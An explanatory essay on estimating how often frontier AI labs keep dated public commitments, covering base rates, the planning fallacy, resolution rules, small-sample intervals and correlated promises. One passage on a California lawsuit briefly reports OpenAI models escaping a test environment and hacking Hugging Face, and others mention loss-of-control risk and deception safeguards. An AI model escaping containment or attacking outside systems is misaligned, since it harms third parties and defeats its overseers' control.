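# Forecasting whether frontier AI labs will keep their dated commitments: base rates and control comparisons

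## Dated promises, forecasts and base rates

A dated commitment is an organisation's public statement that it will do a specific thing by a specific date. Companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence often make such commitments, for example to publish a safety policy, finish a security project or release a model. Outsiders who plan around them need to know how likely the company is to keep them, and the natural evidence is the record of earlier commitments. For AI companies that record is short, and the companies themselves assess much of it.

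Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, made a typical dated promise on 19 October 2026, when it set a goal of publishing a policy proposal on embedded evaluators by 15 December 2026. It added the goal to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public page of safety goals with target dates. Embedded evaluators are independent assessors who work inside an AI company with roughly the access of an employee. The proposal is to explain how governments can support such access, including who funds the evaluators, what they need to see and what protects their independence.

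An outsider estimating the probability of this on 6 December, with nine days left, would have found much of the available detail encouraging. Anthropic had begun giving employee-like access in October to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, according to the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), so it had experience to write about. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), made embedded evaluators one of five principles for AI legislation. But Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) had conceded in September that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see and no settled system for funding them, two of the things the proposal has to address. The roadmap also carries a notice that its goals may change.

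Amodei described his essay as an early outline of possible legislation. A lenient judge might count it as the promised proposal, while a stricter one would wait for a separate document on funding, access and independence. An outsider's probability therefore means little without a rule for what counts as the proposal.

One careful reader of these facts might give a 60% chance that the proposal will be out by the end of 15 December, and another might give 90%. Whether or not it is out by then, the outcome will not prove either reader wrong. Finding out which of them forecasts better takes many promises and a standard to compare their forecasts against.

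### The labs and what they promise

The frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* lists Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI as participants in a pilot assessment of risks from AI agents inside such companies. Elon Musk's xAI usually counts as a frontier lab too.

The labs' dated promises differ in how much control the company has over the outcome. Promises to publish a document are the easiest to keep, since a company that wants to publish one nearly always can. Anthropic can meet the second policy goal in its roadmap, due on 15 January 2027, by publishing either a proposal on the pace of AI development or its reasons for not making one. Promises about safety measures are harder to keep. The same roadmap sets a goal of having a system that investigates attacks with little or no human involvement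 by 1 January 2027, and of completing "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. Engineers may fail to build the system, and somebody has to judge whether enough of the improvements have been made. Product release dates depend on test results and on what competitors do. Dates for new computing capacity also depend on chip suppliers, builders and power companies.

Counting kept dates measures a lab's reliability, not its safety, and a lab may delay for a good reason. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining (the first large stage of building a model) for its next frontier system from November 2026 to January 2027. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), it did this to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment.

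Anthropic says it names dates in public because a public goal acts as a "forcing function" that helps many departments work together. AI Lab Watch, a project that tracks the labs' safety commitments, similarly argued that a lab becomes more likely to carry out a good action once it announces it. If this is right, labs should keep their published dates more often than their private ones, but outsiders cannot check this because they never see the private ones.

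Governments and the public rely on these promises because few laws back them. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, set the first American safety and transparency requirements for frontier AI, according to Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025). Federal legislation had largely stalled by the end of November 2026, as Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, but that could change when Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027.

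Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement, in September 2026 (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). They agreed to set up internal controls, a team that checks those controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee all of this. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*). According to InfoCom, Amodei thinks this is too weak, because a single company's retreat from its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public. If labs kept nine dated promises in ten, a legislator could reasonably wait for the next one to fall due, but if they kept only five in ten, the legislator would want a legal requirement, or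 at least a plan in case the labs don't deliver.

### Probabilities, base rates and reference classes

A probability forecast states how likely an event is as a number between 0 and 1 (or 0% and 100%). Companies seldom give one. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, an archive of former goals, includes a February 2026 goal to build an in-house method for finding weaknesses in the company's safeguards that would match or beat the outside participants in its reward programme. The company wrote that it had "moderate confidence" of success by 1 January 2027, and it finished in October. That phrase would have been just as consistent with failure. A forecast of 70% is easier to check, because if a forecaster gives a 70% chance to each of a hundred promises and companies keep only forty of them, the forecaster was too confident.

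The simplest source for such a number is the base rate, the share of comparable past commitments that people or companies kept. If a kitchen fitter promises to finish by Friday, and he finished 8 of his last 20 jobs by the promised day, the base rate is 8/20, or 40%. His customer may object that her kitchen is small, and that he finished 4 of his 5 small kitchens on time, or 80%. The reference class is the set of past cases treated as comparable. Changing it here doubles the estimate, but the new estimate is based on only five jobs.

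Choosing between the two figures involves a trade-off, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described in *Intuitive Prediction* (1977) using the sales of a new book as their example. The broadest class, all books of the same general type, gives the firmest statistics but may include books too different to compare. The author's own earlier books are the most natural comparison, but they are few, and the new one may do better or worse than any of them. Kahneman and Tversky also noticed that changing the question can make unlike cases comparable. Development costs in two different industries have little in common, but the percentage by which each project overran its budget reflects how realistic planners are in general. Dated promises can be compared in the same way. A policy paper and a security system are very different pieces of work, but one can check whether each was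 ready by its promised date.

Scorers compare a forecaster with a simple rule, such as giving every promise the base rate as its probability. A forecaster who cannot beat that rule over many promises has shown no knowledge beyond the base rate.

### The planning fallacy

To predict when a project will finish, most people start with its details, such as who is working on it, what remains to be done and what might go wrong. Kahneman and Tversky called this the internal approach and contrasted it with an external approach, which starts with how long similar projects usually take. Later writers call these the inside view and the outside view. The internal approach tends to produce dates that are too early, an error Kahneman and Tversky named the planning fallacy. People make this error even when they have missed many earlier schedules, and often even when they lose something by underestimating.

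Projects run late partly because small risks add up. A building opens on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather holds. Each setback is unlikely, so a planner who considers them one at a time dismisses them all. But if there are ten possible setbacks, each with an independent 5% chance, the chance of avoiding them all is 0.95^10, or about 60%. According to Kahneman and Tversky, planners who sense this and add a margin usually add too little, because they stay anchored to their first estimate.

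Kahneman was once working with a team on a textbook for a ministry of education and asked everyone to write down how long a finished draft would take. He recalled in McKinsey Quarterly that the answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done. The expert said that about 40% had never finished and the others had taken seven to ten years, and he rated the present team slightly below average. According to Collins in *The outside view*, the book took eight years and nobody ever used it. This is a single anecdote, chosen because it turned out so badly. Its most instructive detail is that the expert already knew this record when he wrote down roughly the same figure as everyone else.

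Kahneman and Tversky recommended that forecasters start from the average of the reference class and move towards their impression of the case only as far as such impressions have proved reliable. If impressions have no predictive value, the forecast for every case is the average. They added that nobody had yet tested their procedure systematically.

The best-known experiments came later, from Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*. They telephoned 37 psychology students who were close to finishing an honours thesis and asked each for a best estimate of the submission date, then for the dates if everything went as well as possible and as badly as possible. The course coordinator recorded when the theses came in. The best estimates averaged 33.9 days, but the theses took an average of 55.5, not counting four students who had still not submitted two semesters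 later. Only 29.7% of the students finished by their best estimate, and only 48.7% by their worst-case date. Students who named later dates did tend to finish later, with a correlation of 0.77, so the estimates were informative about how long each project would take relative to the others. They were too early on average, and a base rate can correct that error.

In another study, students thought aloud while they made their predictions. On average, 71% of their thoughts concerned plans for the work, about 7% past experience and 3% possible problems. The researchers then tried to get people to use their past experience. They gave 123 students a computer tutorial that took about an hour, with a deadline one or two weeks away. One group only predicted when they would finish, and 29.3% of them met their prediction. A second group first recalled how early they had finished similar work, and slightly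 more of them (38.1%) met their prediction. A third group also had to work out what finish date their usual habits implied this time and describe how they might come to finish then. In this group 60% met their prediction, and the average optimism almost disappeared.

However, the third group's individual predictions were no more accurate than the first group's. They were typically off by 1.9 days, early or late, compared with 1.8 days in the first group. The exercise had made some students too pessimistic, and their errors offset those of students who were still too optimistic. Past experience was also an imperfect guide, since the students remembered finishing such work about a day before the deadline and most finished this task earlier than that.

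Outside observers aren't always more accurate either. Buehler and his colleagues asked other students to predict when members of the first group would finish. These observers thought much more about past performance and possible obstacles, and they predicted 8.5 days on average. The students doing the work had predicted 5.5 days and took 6.8, so the observers' error was slightly larger, in the opposite direction. Forecasters who doubt every corporate promise on principle may likewise be too pessimistic.

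All this evidence comes from students and small tasks. *Backward planning* cites later research that found the same bias in work-related tasks, and Kahneman and Tversky pointed to a 1970 study of engineers who underestimated repair times at power stations. But companies have motives that students lack. A lab may name an early date to impress legislators, or a late one to be sure of keeping it. The student experiments also found that people missed the dates they had predicted for themselves far more often than the deadlines others had set for them, which bears directly on the labs.

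| Task | Average certainty of meeting own date | Finished by own date | Met outside deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honours thesis | – | 29.7% | – |
| School project, due to be done within a week | 74.1% | 37.1% | 80.6% |
| Personal task, such as mending a bicycle | 69.9% | 42.5% | – |
| School project, due to be done within two weeks | 83.5% | 43.6% | 75.0% |

The 80.6% figure covers the 62 students in the one-week study who had an outside deadline. Half of the students in that study knew the researchers would check their predictions, and they were just as optimistic as the rest.

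Anthropic's 15 December date resembles both kinds of deadline. The company chose it, as the students chose their own dates. Publication then made it a deadline of sorts, but the company can move it, and the only penalty for missing it is embarrassment. The students' figures would suggest anything from a 30% to an 80% chance that the policy proposal meets its date, depending on which comparison one uses. That range is too wide to be of much use. Narrowing it requires counting promises that companies have made, after first defining what counts as a promise and what counts as keeping it.

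## What counts as a commitment, and as keeping it

A dated commitment has four parts: who makes the promise, what they will do, by when, and how anyone can check that they did it. Anthropic's published safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), sets out how the company tests for severe risks and what it does when it finds them. For example, it commits Anthropic to publishing a Risk Report, an overall assessment of the dangers its models pose, every three to six months. If one report appears on 1 March, the next is due by 1 September, and anyone can check on the company's website.

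Many company statements resemble commitments but are only predictions or plans. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* predicted in July 2023 that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) could arrive this decade. OpenAI did not promise to make that happen, so it will not have broken a commitment if the prediction is wrong. In the same announcement, OpenAI said it was planning to share more about its research roadmap in the future. A plan tells outsiders what a company currently intends but leaves it free to change its mind. AI Lab Watch has urged labs to explain their plans publicly but to distinguish them from binding commitments.

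Non-binding goals are harder to classify. Anthropic describes the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap as "not hard commitments" and intends them to be ambitious. Yet they have all four parts, including a date and an undertaking to report whether the company met them. A forecaster wants to know whether the work will be finished on time, and can check that in the same way whatever the goal is called. But the company may meet these goals less often than firmer promises, because a company that sets ambitious goals expects to miss some. A count should therefore include such goals but tag them, so that readers can calculate a separate rate for firmer promises.

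Standing promises, which have no date, are better left out of the count. For example, Anthropic promises to keep a Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out its scaling policy. It could break this promise on any day, but it can never finish keeping it. If a scorer checked each year whether somebody had held the post throughout, this one easy promise would add a success every year, and a handful like it would outweigh the harder promises.

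A conditional promise falls due, and enters the count, only when its condition is met. For example, if Anthropic determines that a model it uses internally could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models, it has 30 days to publish a discussion of how that model changes its risk analysis. Anthropic reaches that conclusion in private, so outsiders may never learn that the promise fell due. Other conditions depend on competitors. Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, but only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a condition of this kind applies. AI Lab Watch advised that a lab whose promise depends on other labs should also explain how it could get the assurance it needs from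 them.

### Five verdicts

Once a commitment falls due, it gets one of five verdicts. Suppose again that a kitchen fitter promises to finish by Friday. The promise is *kept* if he finishes by then and *missed* if Friday ends with the kitchen unfinished. It is *moved* if he calls on Wednesday to change the date to next Tuesday, and *withdrawn* if he calls to cancel the job. It is *unknown* if the customer was abroad and nobody can find out when he finished.

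When a case seems to fit two verdicts, timing determines which one applies. A fitter who promises to finish by Friday has missed the promise if he rings on Saturday with a new date, because the original date has already passed. If he asks for more time on Wednesday but still finishes on Friday, he has kept it.

AI companies' promises are seldom this clear. A grader needs a resolution rule, written before anyone knows the outcome, for deciding which verdict a commitment gets. Three disputed promises show the problems such a rule has to handle.

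### The 20% computing pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. (Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models.) The pledge came from a named organisation and had an amount and a period ending in July 2027, but OpenAI gave outsiders no way to check it.

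Less than a year later, OpenAI disbanded the team, which had about 25 members. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that it had never received anything close to the promised share. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and its leaders routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips between budgets. The company did not respond to Kahn's questions. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, wrote publicly that it had sometimes struggled for compute. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later reported that the team's share was about 1–2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware.

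This is fairly convincing as an account of how OpenAI treated the team, but it is harder to establish whether OpenAI broke the pledge as worded. One of Kahn's sources said the company never made clear how to calculate the 20%. It might have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and the bulk in the fourth. On that last reading, a team with 1–2% in its first year was on schedule. OpenAI had also pledged the compute to the problem as a whole and expected many teams to contribute, so alignment work elsewhere in the company could count towards the total.

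To settle the matter, outsiders would have needed to know how much compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 and how much of it went to alignment. The employees who might have told them had reasons to keep quiet. Kahn's sources feared for their jobs or their shares in the company, and OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to take back shares from former staff who criticised it. (Sam Altman, its chief executive, said that OpenAI had never used this power and was changing the agreements.)

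The pledge still has seven months to run in December 2026, so it cannot be graded yet. A grader who has only this evidence in July 2027 will have to record it as unknown. Another grader might read it as a promise to the Superalignment team and call it missed, because that team no longer exists to receive anything.

### The withdrawn promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set out levels of AI capability and the safeguards each required. The company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the next level's safeguards in place before its models reached that level. Anthropic dropped this promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Until then, the promise had never required it to pause.

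Anthropic's main reason for changing its policy is that the danger depends on what all the leading developers do. If Anthropic stopped to add safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would become less able to do safety research. It now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it has moved some of the most demanding safeguards to the industry list. Williams and Freund describe a further reason in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI. The old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had reached a higher capability level, because that would have meant expensive safeguards or even a pause.

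The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people had relied on the old promises when they made important decisions. He thought the old levels were useful to outsiders because Anthropic would have to do what it had agreed, even if that became expensive, or admit that it had not. He called the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change it at any time and decides for itself whether its safety arguments are strong enough.

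Williams and Freund also reacted negatively at first but came to a more favourable view. They had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would really pause. They also pointed to an escape clause in a footnote. In 2023 it covered only an extreme emergency, but from the second version onwards it allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. They preferred an honest withdrawal to a promise the company would not keep. But they agreed that Anthropic had given the impression that the promise was binding and had failed to correct it.

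In the narrow sense, Anthropic did not break its promise by withdrawing it, because it never refused a pause that the promise required. But the promise was valuable because it was supposed to hold when Anthropic had a lot to lose by pausing. An insurer that cancels flood cover while the river is rising has not refused a claim, but its customers have lost the protection they were counting on. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared had not arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for, which is when those who relied on the promise would most have wanted it. The escape clause weakens their complaint, but mainly for those who had read it, since it was in a footnote.

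Graders should record an openly dropped promise as withdrawn rather than missed, because the company at least gave people notice. Forecasters should still count a withdrawn dated commitment as not kept. Otherwise a lab could have a perfect record by cancelling whatever it was about to miss. The pause promise had no date, and nobody has shown that its condition was ever met, so it doesn't belong in a count of dated commitments.

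### Risk assessments due at each release

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing models without the risk assessments it had promised. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, part of the state's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, backs this promise by requiring a large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The developer largely chooses what the framework promises. By the time it releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of the catastrophic-risk assessments it made under the framework, which it can include in the model's system card, the technical document that accompanies a release. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it.

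OpenAI published its framework for California's AI safety law in May 2026. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), the company was to assign each new model a tier from one to three in four categories of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, meaning people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down. OpenAI published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July, or GPT-6 Astra in September.

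OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law. It had assessed the models under an older policy, the Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and had given Astra the highest rating for cyber risk. The Midas Project pointed out that the older policy has no assessment for loss of control. Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* (2026) reports that Astra's documentation does describe a system that monitors the model for misaligned behaviour in real time. But the Midas Project argues that without a tier, outsiders cannot tell whether Astra has the safeguards that OpenAI's framework requires.

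The wording of the promise partly supports each side. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that the company estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and publishes details of its assessments "in system cards or in other reporting" when a model launches. It does not expressly promise to publish the tiers. The charge is weakest on harmful manipulation, since OpenAI defined no tiers for it and prefers to deal with it by monitoring models after release. The charge is stronger on loss of control. OpenAI described most of those tiers as exploratory, but it also wrote that it currently estimates the severity and probability of loss-of-control risks, so it should have published some details of that estimate with each model.

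The courts may not settle this. California sued OpenAI in November, but over a July incident in which OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state alleges unfair competition and public nuisance, and no court had ruled on either claim when IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) appeared.

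A promise of this kind has an exact due date, the launch day of each new model, so three launches give a grader three commitments to judge. All three verdicts depend on the same reading of the same sentences, so they are not independent evidence about OpenAI's reliability.

### Choices in a resolution rule

Disputes about wording are hardest to settle once a company has acted. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that in February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with a "high" rating for cyber risk, without the safeguards against deception and sabotage that the Preparedness Framework required at that level. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were required only for models that could also work independently for long periods, and that this model could not. It conceded that the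 wording was "ambiguous" and tried to clarify it in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode read the relevant documents and saw no ambiguity. If a grader had written down a reading before the release, the verdict would at least not have depended on which side argued better afterwards.

A grading rule must first specify which deadline counts. Anthropic can revise its roadmap, although it says it will try not to weaken goals simply because it cannot achieve them. If graders use the latest date, a company can keep every commitment by postponing the deadline. Graders should use the original date and record separately whether the company met the revised one.

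It is simpler to allow no grace period and record how many days late each item was, so that readers who prefer a week's grace can apply it themselves. A paper that comes out a day late is usually just as useful, which is a reason to allow some grace. But no particular length is obviously right, and the choice can change many verdicts at once when companies share a deadline, as they did after the 2024 Seoul summit.

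When a lab delivers only part of what it promised, the grader needs a threshold for counting the commitment as kept. Anthropic's "strong majority" of security improvements doesn't specify a number, so one grader might accept 60% of the list and another might want 80%. Either figure will do if the grader picks it in advance. Giving partial credit instead makes the result hard to compare with a forecast of whether the lab would keep its commitment.

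The choice of grader matters too. Companies know their own work best, but they also benefit most from a generous verdict. Anthropic sets its roadmap goals and judges its own progress, which Williams and Freund liken to grading one's own homework. It also promises an outside review about once a year, but the review covers only whether it followed its main procedures. A watchdog has the opposite incentive, because reporting violations brings it attention. Two graders who work separately and have no stake in the result are better than either the company or a watchdog.

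When evidence is missing, the verdict should depend on the kind of promise. If a company promised to publish a document and nobody can find it after a proper search, the promise counts as missed. If it promised a private security project, the verdict is unknown, because the company may have finished the work without leaving any public trace. Presuming failure whenever a company offers no proof would give companies a reason to provide it, but the count would then mix up how often companies deliver with how open they are. Unknown cases can also change a rate substantially, so readers need to see how many there are.

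### A model rule for one commitment

For Anthropic's promised proposal on embedded evaluators, a grader might write this rule on 6 December:

| Point | Rule |
|---|---|
| Promise | Anthropic will publish a proposal on how governments can support embedded evaluators |
| Due | End of 15 December 2026, San Francisco time, with no grace period |
| Kept | By then, Anthropic's website carries a document that makes a recommendation to governments on each of three topics: who funds the evaluators, what they need to see and what protects their independence |
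| Missed | No such document by the deadline, and no change to the goal before it. A document on only two of the topics is not enough |
| Moved | No such document by the deadline, but Anthropic announced a later date before it |
| Withdrawn | No such document by the deadline, but Anthropic dropped the goal before it |
| Unknown | Anthropic states that it published the document in time, but the graders can neither find a copy nor confirm the date |
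| Evidence | The graders search Anthropic's website and dated copies in web archives until 22 December |
| Graders | Two people with no ties to Anthropic or its competitors, who work separately and publish both verdicts |

Under the same rule, Amodei's November essay counts if it is on Anthropic's website and makes a recommendation on all three topics, and otherwise does not.

Suppose Anthropic publishes a ten-page paper on 14 December. It recommends that evaluators see the results of internal safety tests, and that companies should not be able to dismiss evaluators for critical findings. On funding, it recommends that governments study three options and choose one within a year. One grader decides Anthropic kept the promise, because the paper makes a recommendation to governments on funding. The other decides Anthropic missed it, because a recommendation to study the options leaves open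 who should pay. Both read the paper carefully and applied the rule honestly. An extra clause in the rule would have settled this case, but nobody can foresee every document a company might publish.

When graders disagree about whether a company kept a commitment, they should report the disagreement instead of arguing until one gives way. Suppose they judge 20 commitments, agree that the company kept 12 and did not keep 4, and disagree about the other 4. The share of commitments kept is then between 60% (12/20) and 80% (16/20).

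## How to estimate the rate of kept promises

If a lab kept 9 of the 12 promises that fell due, its base rate is 75%. The main difficulty is deciding which promises to count as due and which as kept. Corporate promises to cut carbon emissions show how much these choices can change the rate.

### Missing outcomes

*Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets* (Lu, Kim and Jiang) tracks 1,041 companies whose emissions targets ended in 2020. Of these, 633 achieved their targets and 88 failed. The researchers could find no outcome for the other 320, which they call "disappeared" firms.

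Finnair, for example, announced in 2017 that by 2020 it would cut the intensity of its carbon emissions by about 17% from 2013 levels. According to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability*, the airline's financial statements no longer mentioned that target by 2020. Finnair had set new targets for 2025 and 2045 instead.

The share of companies that kept their promise depends on what one assumes about the 320:

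| Assumption about the disappeared targets | Kept | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All succeeded | 953 of 1,041 | 92% |
| They did as well as the others, so a scorer can leave them out | 633 of 721 | 88% |
| 63% failed | about 751 of 1,041 | 72% |
| All failed | 633 of 1,041 | 61% |

A check of 117 firms that had aimed to cut their absolute emissions, but whose outcomes were missing, found that 63% would have failed. Among companies that reported an outcome, only 12% failed. Companies with bad results were evidently much more likely to leave their outcomes unreported, so the 88% success rate is too high.

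The 72% figure is better, but it assumes that the remaining 203 disappeared firms failed as often as the 117. Nobody has checked those 203, and they may have had different kinds of target. If they all succeeded, the overall rate would be 84%, and if they all failed, it would be 65%. Checking only about a third of the missing cases therefore narrowed the range from 61%–92% to 65%–84%. A scorer with a long list of unknown verdicts should likewise pick some at random and investigate them thoroughly, because they will usually learn more from this than from adding promises with easy outcomes.

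The failures got little attention. Lu and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies that failed. Of those companies, 26 acknowledged falling short of the target, and only 16 used words such as "missing" or "fail to achieve". News media covered three of the 88 failures, all of which the companies had already admitted in their own reports. The researchers found no coverage of the disappeared targets. Journalists follow AI labs more closely than they follow most companies' emissions, but a scorer still shouldn't take the absence of bad news about a promise as evidence that the lab kept it.

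### Small samples

A lab that has made two promises and kept both has a perfect record, but no sensible forecaster would give its third promise a 100% chance. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a correction in the eighteenth century. If a lab kept k promises out of n, his rule puts the probability that it keeps the next one at

(k + 1)/(n + 2).

This is the same as adding one imaginary kept promise and one imaginary broken one to the record. Two kept promises out of two becomes 3/4, or 75%, and nine out of twelve becomes 10/14, or 71%. The correction hardly matters once the record is long. For 90 out of 120, it only lowers the estimate from 75% to 74.6%.

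The rule follows from a model in which a lab keeps each promise independently with the same unknown probability p. Before seeing any evidence, we consider every value of p between 0 and 1 equally likely. A record of k kept promises and n − k broken ones, in any given order, has probability p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k). Bayes' rule weights each value of p by this probability, which gives the beta distribution Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1), whose mean is (k + 1)/(n + 2). This is called the beta-binomial model. Starting from a different beta distribution, Beta(a, b), works like adding a kept promises and b broken ones to the record, so the estimate becomes (k + a)/(n + a + b).

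Laplace's uniform prior is hard to defend if taken literally, because it treats a lab as equally likely to keep 2% of its promises as 80%. The choice of prior makes little difference with twelve promises but a large one with only two, when a forecaster would do better to choose a and b from the records of similar companies.

The model also matters when forecasting whether a lab will keep several promises in a row. If we knew that a lab's true rate was 71.4%, the chance of it keeping its next ten promises would be 0.714^10, or about 3.5%. For a lab that has kept 9 of 12 promises, the chance under the beta-binomial model is about 8%, because the true rate might be well above 71%, which would make a long unbroken run much more likely.

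A single estimate doesn't show how uncertain it is, so scorers should add an interval. Most textbooks teach p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed share of promises kept and n is the number of promises. For 9 kept out of 12, this interval runs from 51% to nearly 100%. For 12 out of 12, it runs from 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty left.

This interval is supposed to contain the true rate 95% of the time. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated that when the true rate is 50%, it does so 85.4% of the time with 12 cases, 95.1% with 17 and 91.9% with 40, so more cases don't reliably help. For samples of 40 or fewer, they recommend the Wilson interval or the Jeffreys interval, which adds half a success and half a failure to the observed counts and takes its limits from the resulting beta distribution.

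The Wilson interval contains every rate that is reasonably compatible with the record. To test a candidate rate p, one works out how much the observed share would vary by chance if p were true, and keeps p if the observed share lies within 1.96 standard errors of it. Solving for the lowest and highest such p gives, with z = 1.96,

(k + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± (z√n/(n + z²)) × √(p̂(1 − p̂) + z²/(4n)).

For 9 promises kept out of 12, the Wilson interval is 0.69 ± 0.22, or about 0.47 to 0.91. The Jeffreys interval is almost the same, at 0.47 to 0.92. For 12 out of 12, the Wilson interval runs from 0.76 to 1. This is much more believable than the textbook interval, which has zero width when every promise is kept.

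An interval of 0.47 to 0.91 is so wide that a legislator cannot tell from twelve promises whether a lab keeps nine in ten or only five in ten.

### Promises that succeed or fail together

Even that interval is too narrow if the twelve promises are not independent. A lab that loses its head of security may miss three security deadlines in the same quarter. Companies can also share a deadline, as did those that promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish safety frameworks, and one company's decision to publish may push the others to do the same. These links need not bias the estimated rate, but they mean each promise adds less information than an independent one would.

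Medical researchers have the same problem, because patients at one practice tend to resemble each other. Littenberg and MacLean (2006), in *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices*, measured this resemblance for 112 characteristics of patients at 73 practices in and around Vermont. They used the intra-cluster correlation, which is the share of a characteristic's total variation that lies between practices. It ranges from 0, when patients at the same practice are no more alike than patients at different ones, to 1, when patients at the same practice are identical in that characteristic and a researcher learns nothing from a second patient.

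The median correlation was only 0.0185, and for several illnesses it was close to zero. The highest, 0.288, was for whether a patient had received a yearly creatinine test (a check on the kidneys) on time. The correlations for receiving three other routine tests on time were between 0.12 and 0.20. Timeliness therefore depended on the practice much more than most health problems did. A medical practice is very different from an AI lab, but either organisation may or may not have a system for meeting dates. A reasonable first guess for the correlation between promises made by the same lab is 0.1 to 0.3.

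If companies keep 75% of the promises in a group on average, a correlation of 0.3 means that a company that has kept one has an 82.5% chance of keeping another. A company that has missed one has a 52.5% chance of keeping another.

*Intraclass Correlation and Variance in the Characteristics of Primary Care Patients* gives the standard correction, the design effect:

1 + (m − 1) × correlation,

where m is the average number of cases in each group. Dividing the number of cases by the design effect gives the number of independent cases that would carry as much information. For 16 promises in a single group with a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 15 × 0.3 = 5.5. The effective number of promises is 16/5.5, or about 3.

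| Correlation | Effective number, 16 promises in one group | Effective number, 16 promises in four groups of four |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 16 |
| 0.02 | 12.3 | 15.1 |
| 0.1 | 6.4 | 12.3 |
| 0.3 | 2.9 | 8.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 |

If companies kept 12 of the 16, the ordinary Wilson interval would run from about 50% to 90%. Using the effective number in the formula instead, which is rough but workable, widens the interval to about 25% to 96%. With an interval that wide, we can infer almost nothing about the underlying rate from the record.

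The last column of the table shows that four promises from each of four labs are more informative than sixteen from one. The formula accounts for only one kind of grouping, but promises can share both a company and a deadline. A scorer who cannot estimate the correlation should at least state how many companies and separate deadlines the count covers.

### Counting by due date

Suppose a lab sets ten goals in January, all due on 31 December, and has finished three by the end of June. A scorer who counts only settled goals will report a success rate of 3/3, or 100%, because no goal can count as missed until its deadline passes. If the lab finishes three more by the deadline and misses the other four, the true rate is 60%.

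Something similar happened to forecasts about AI on Metaculus, a website where people predict future events. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* covers 41 questions about when something would happen, of which seven had been resolved. Six of the seven events had come earlier than forecasters expected, and five had come very early. But most of the questions concerned distant dates, so only events that came early could have been resolved yet, which makes these results weak evidence that AI was progressing faster than predicted. To account for this, the author went back to all 41 questions and asked how many should have been resolved by then. Forecasters had given four of them a 25% to 50% chance of being resolved by that point, and one of the four had been, which is about what one would expect.

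The remedy is to count commitments by due-date cohort. A scorer groups all the commitments originally due in the same period and counts them together once the period is over. Anthropic finished its goal of finding weaknesses in its own safeguards in October 2026, but the goal was due on 1 January 2027, so it should be counted with the other goals due in January. Goals that a lab drops early should also wait, because counting them immediately would also bias the rate, but downward. The drawback is that this method can't measure whether a lab is keeping its most recent promises until their dates arrive.

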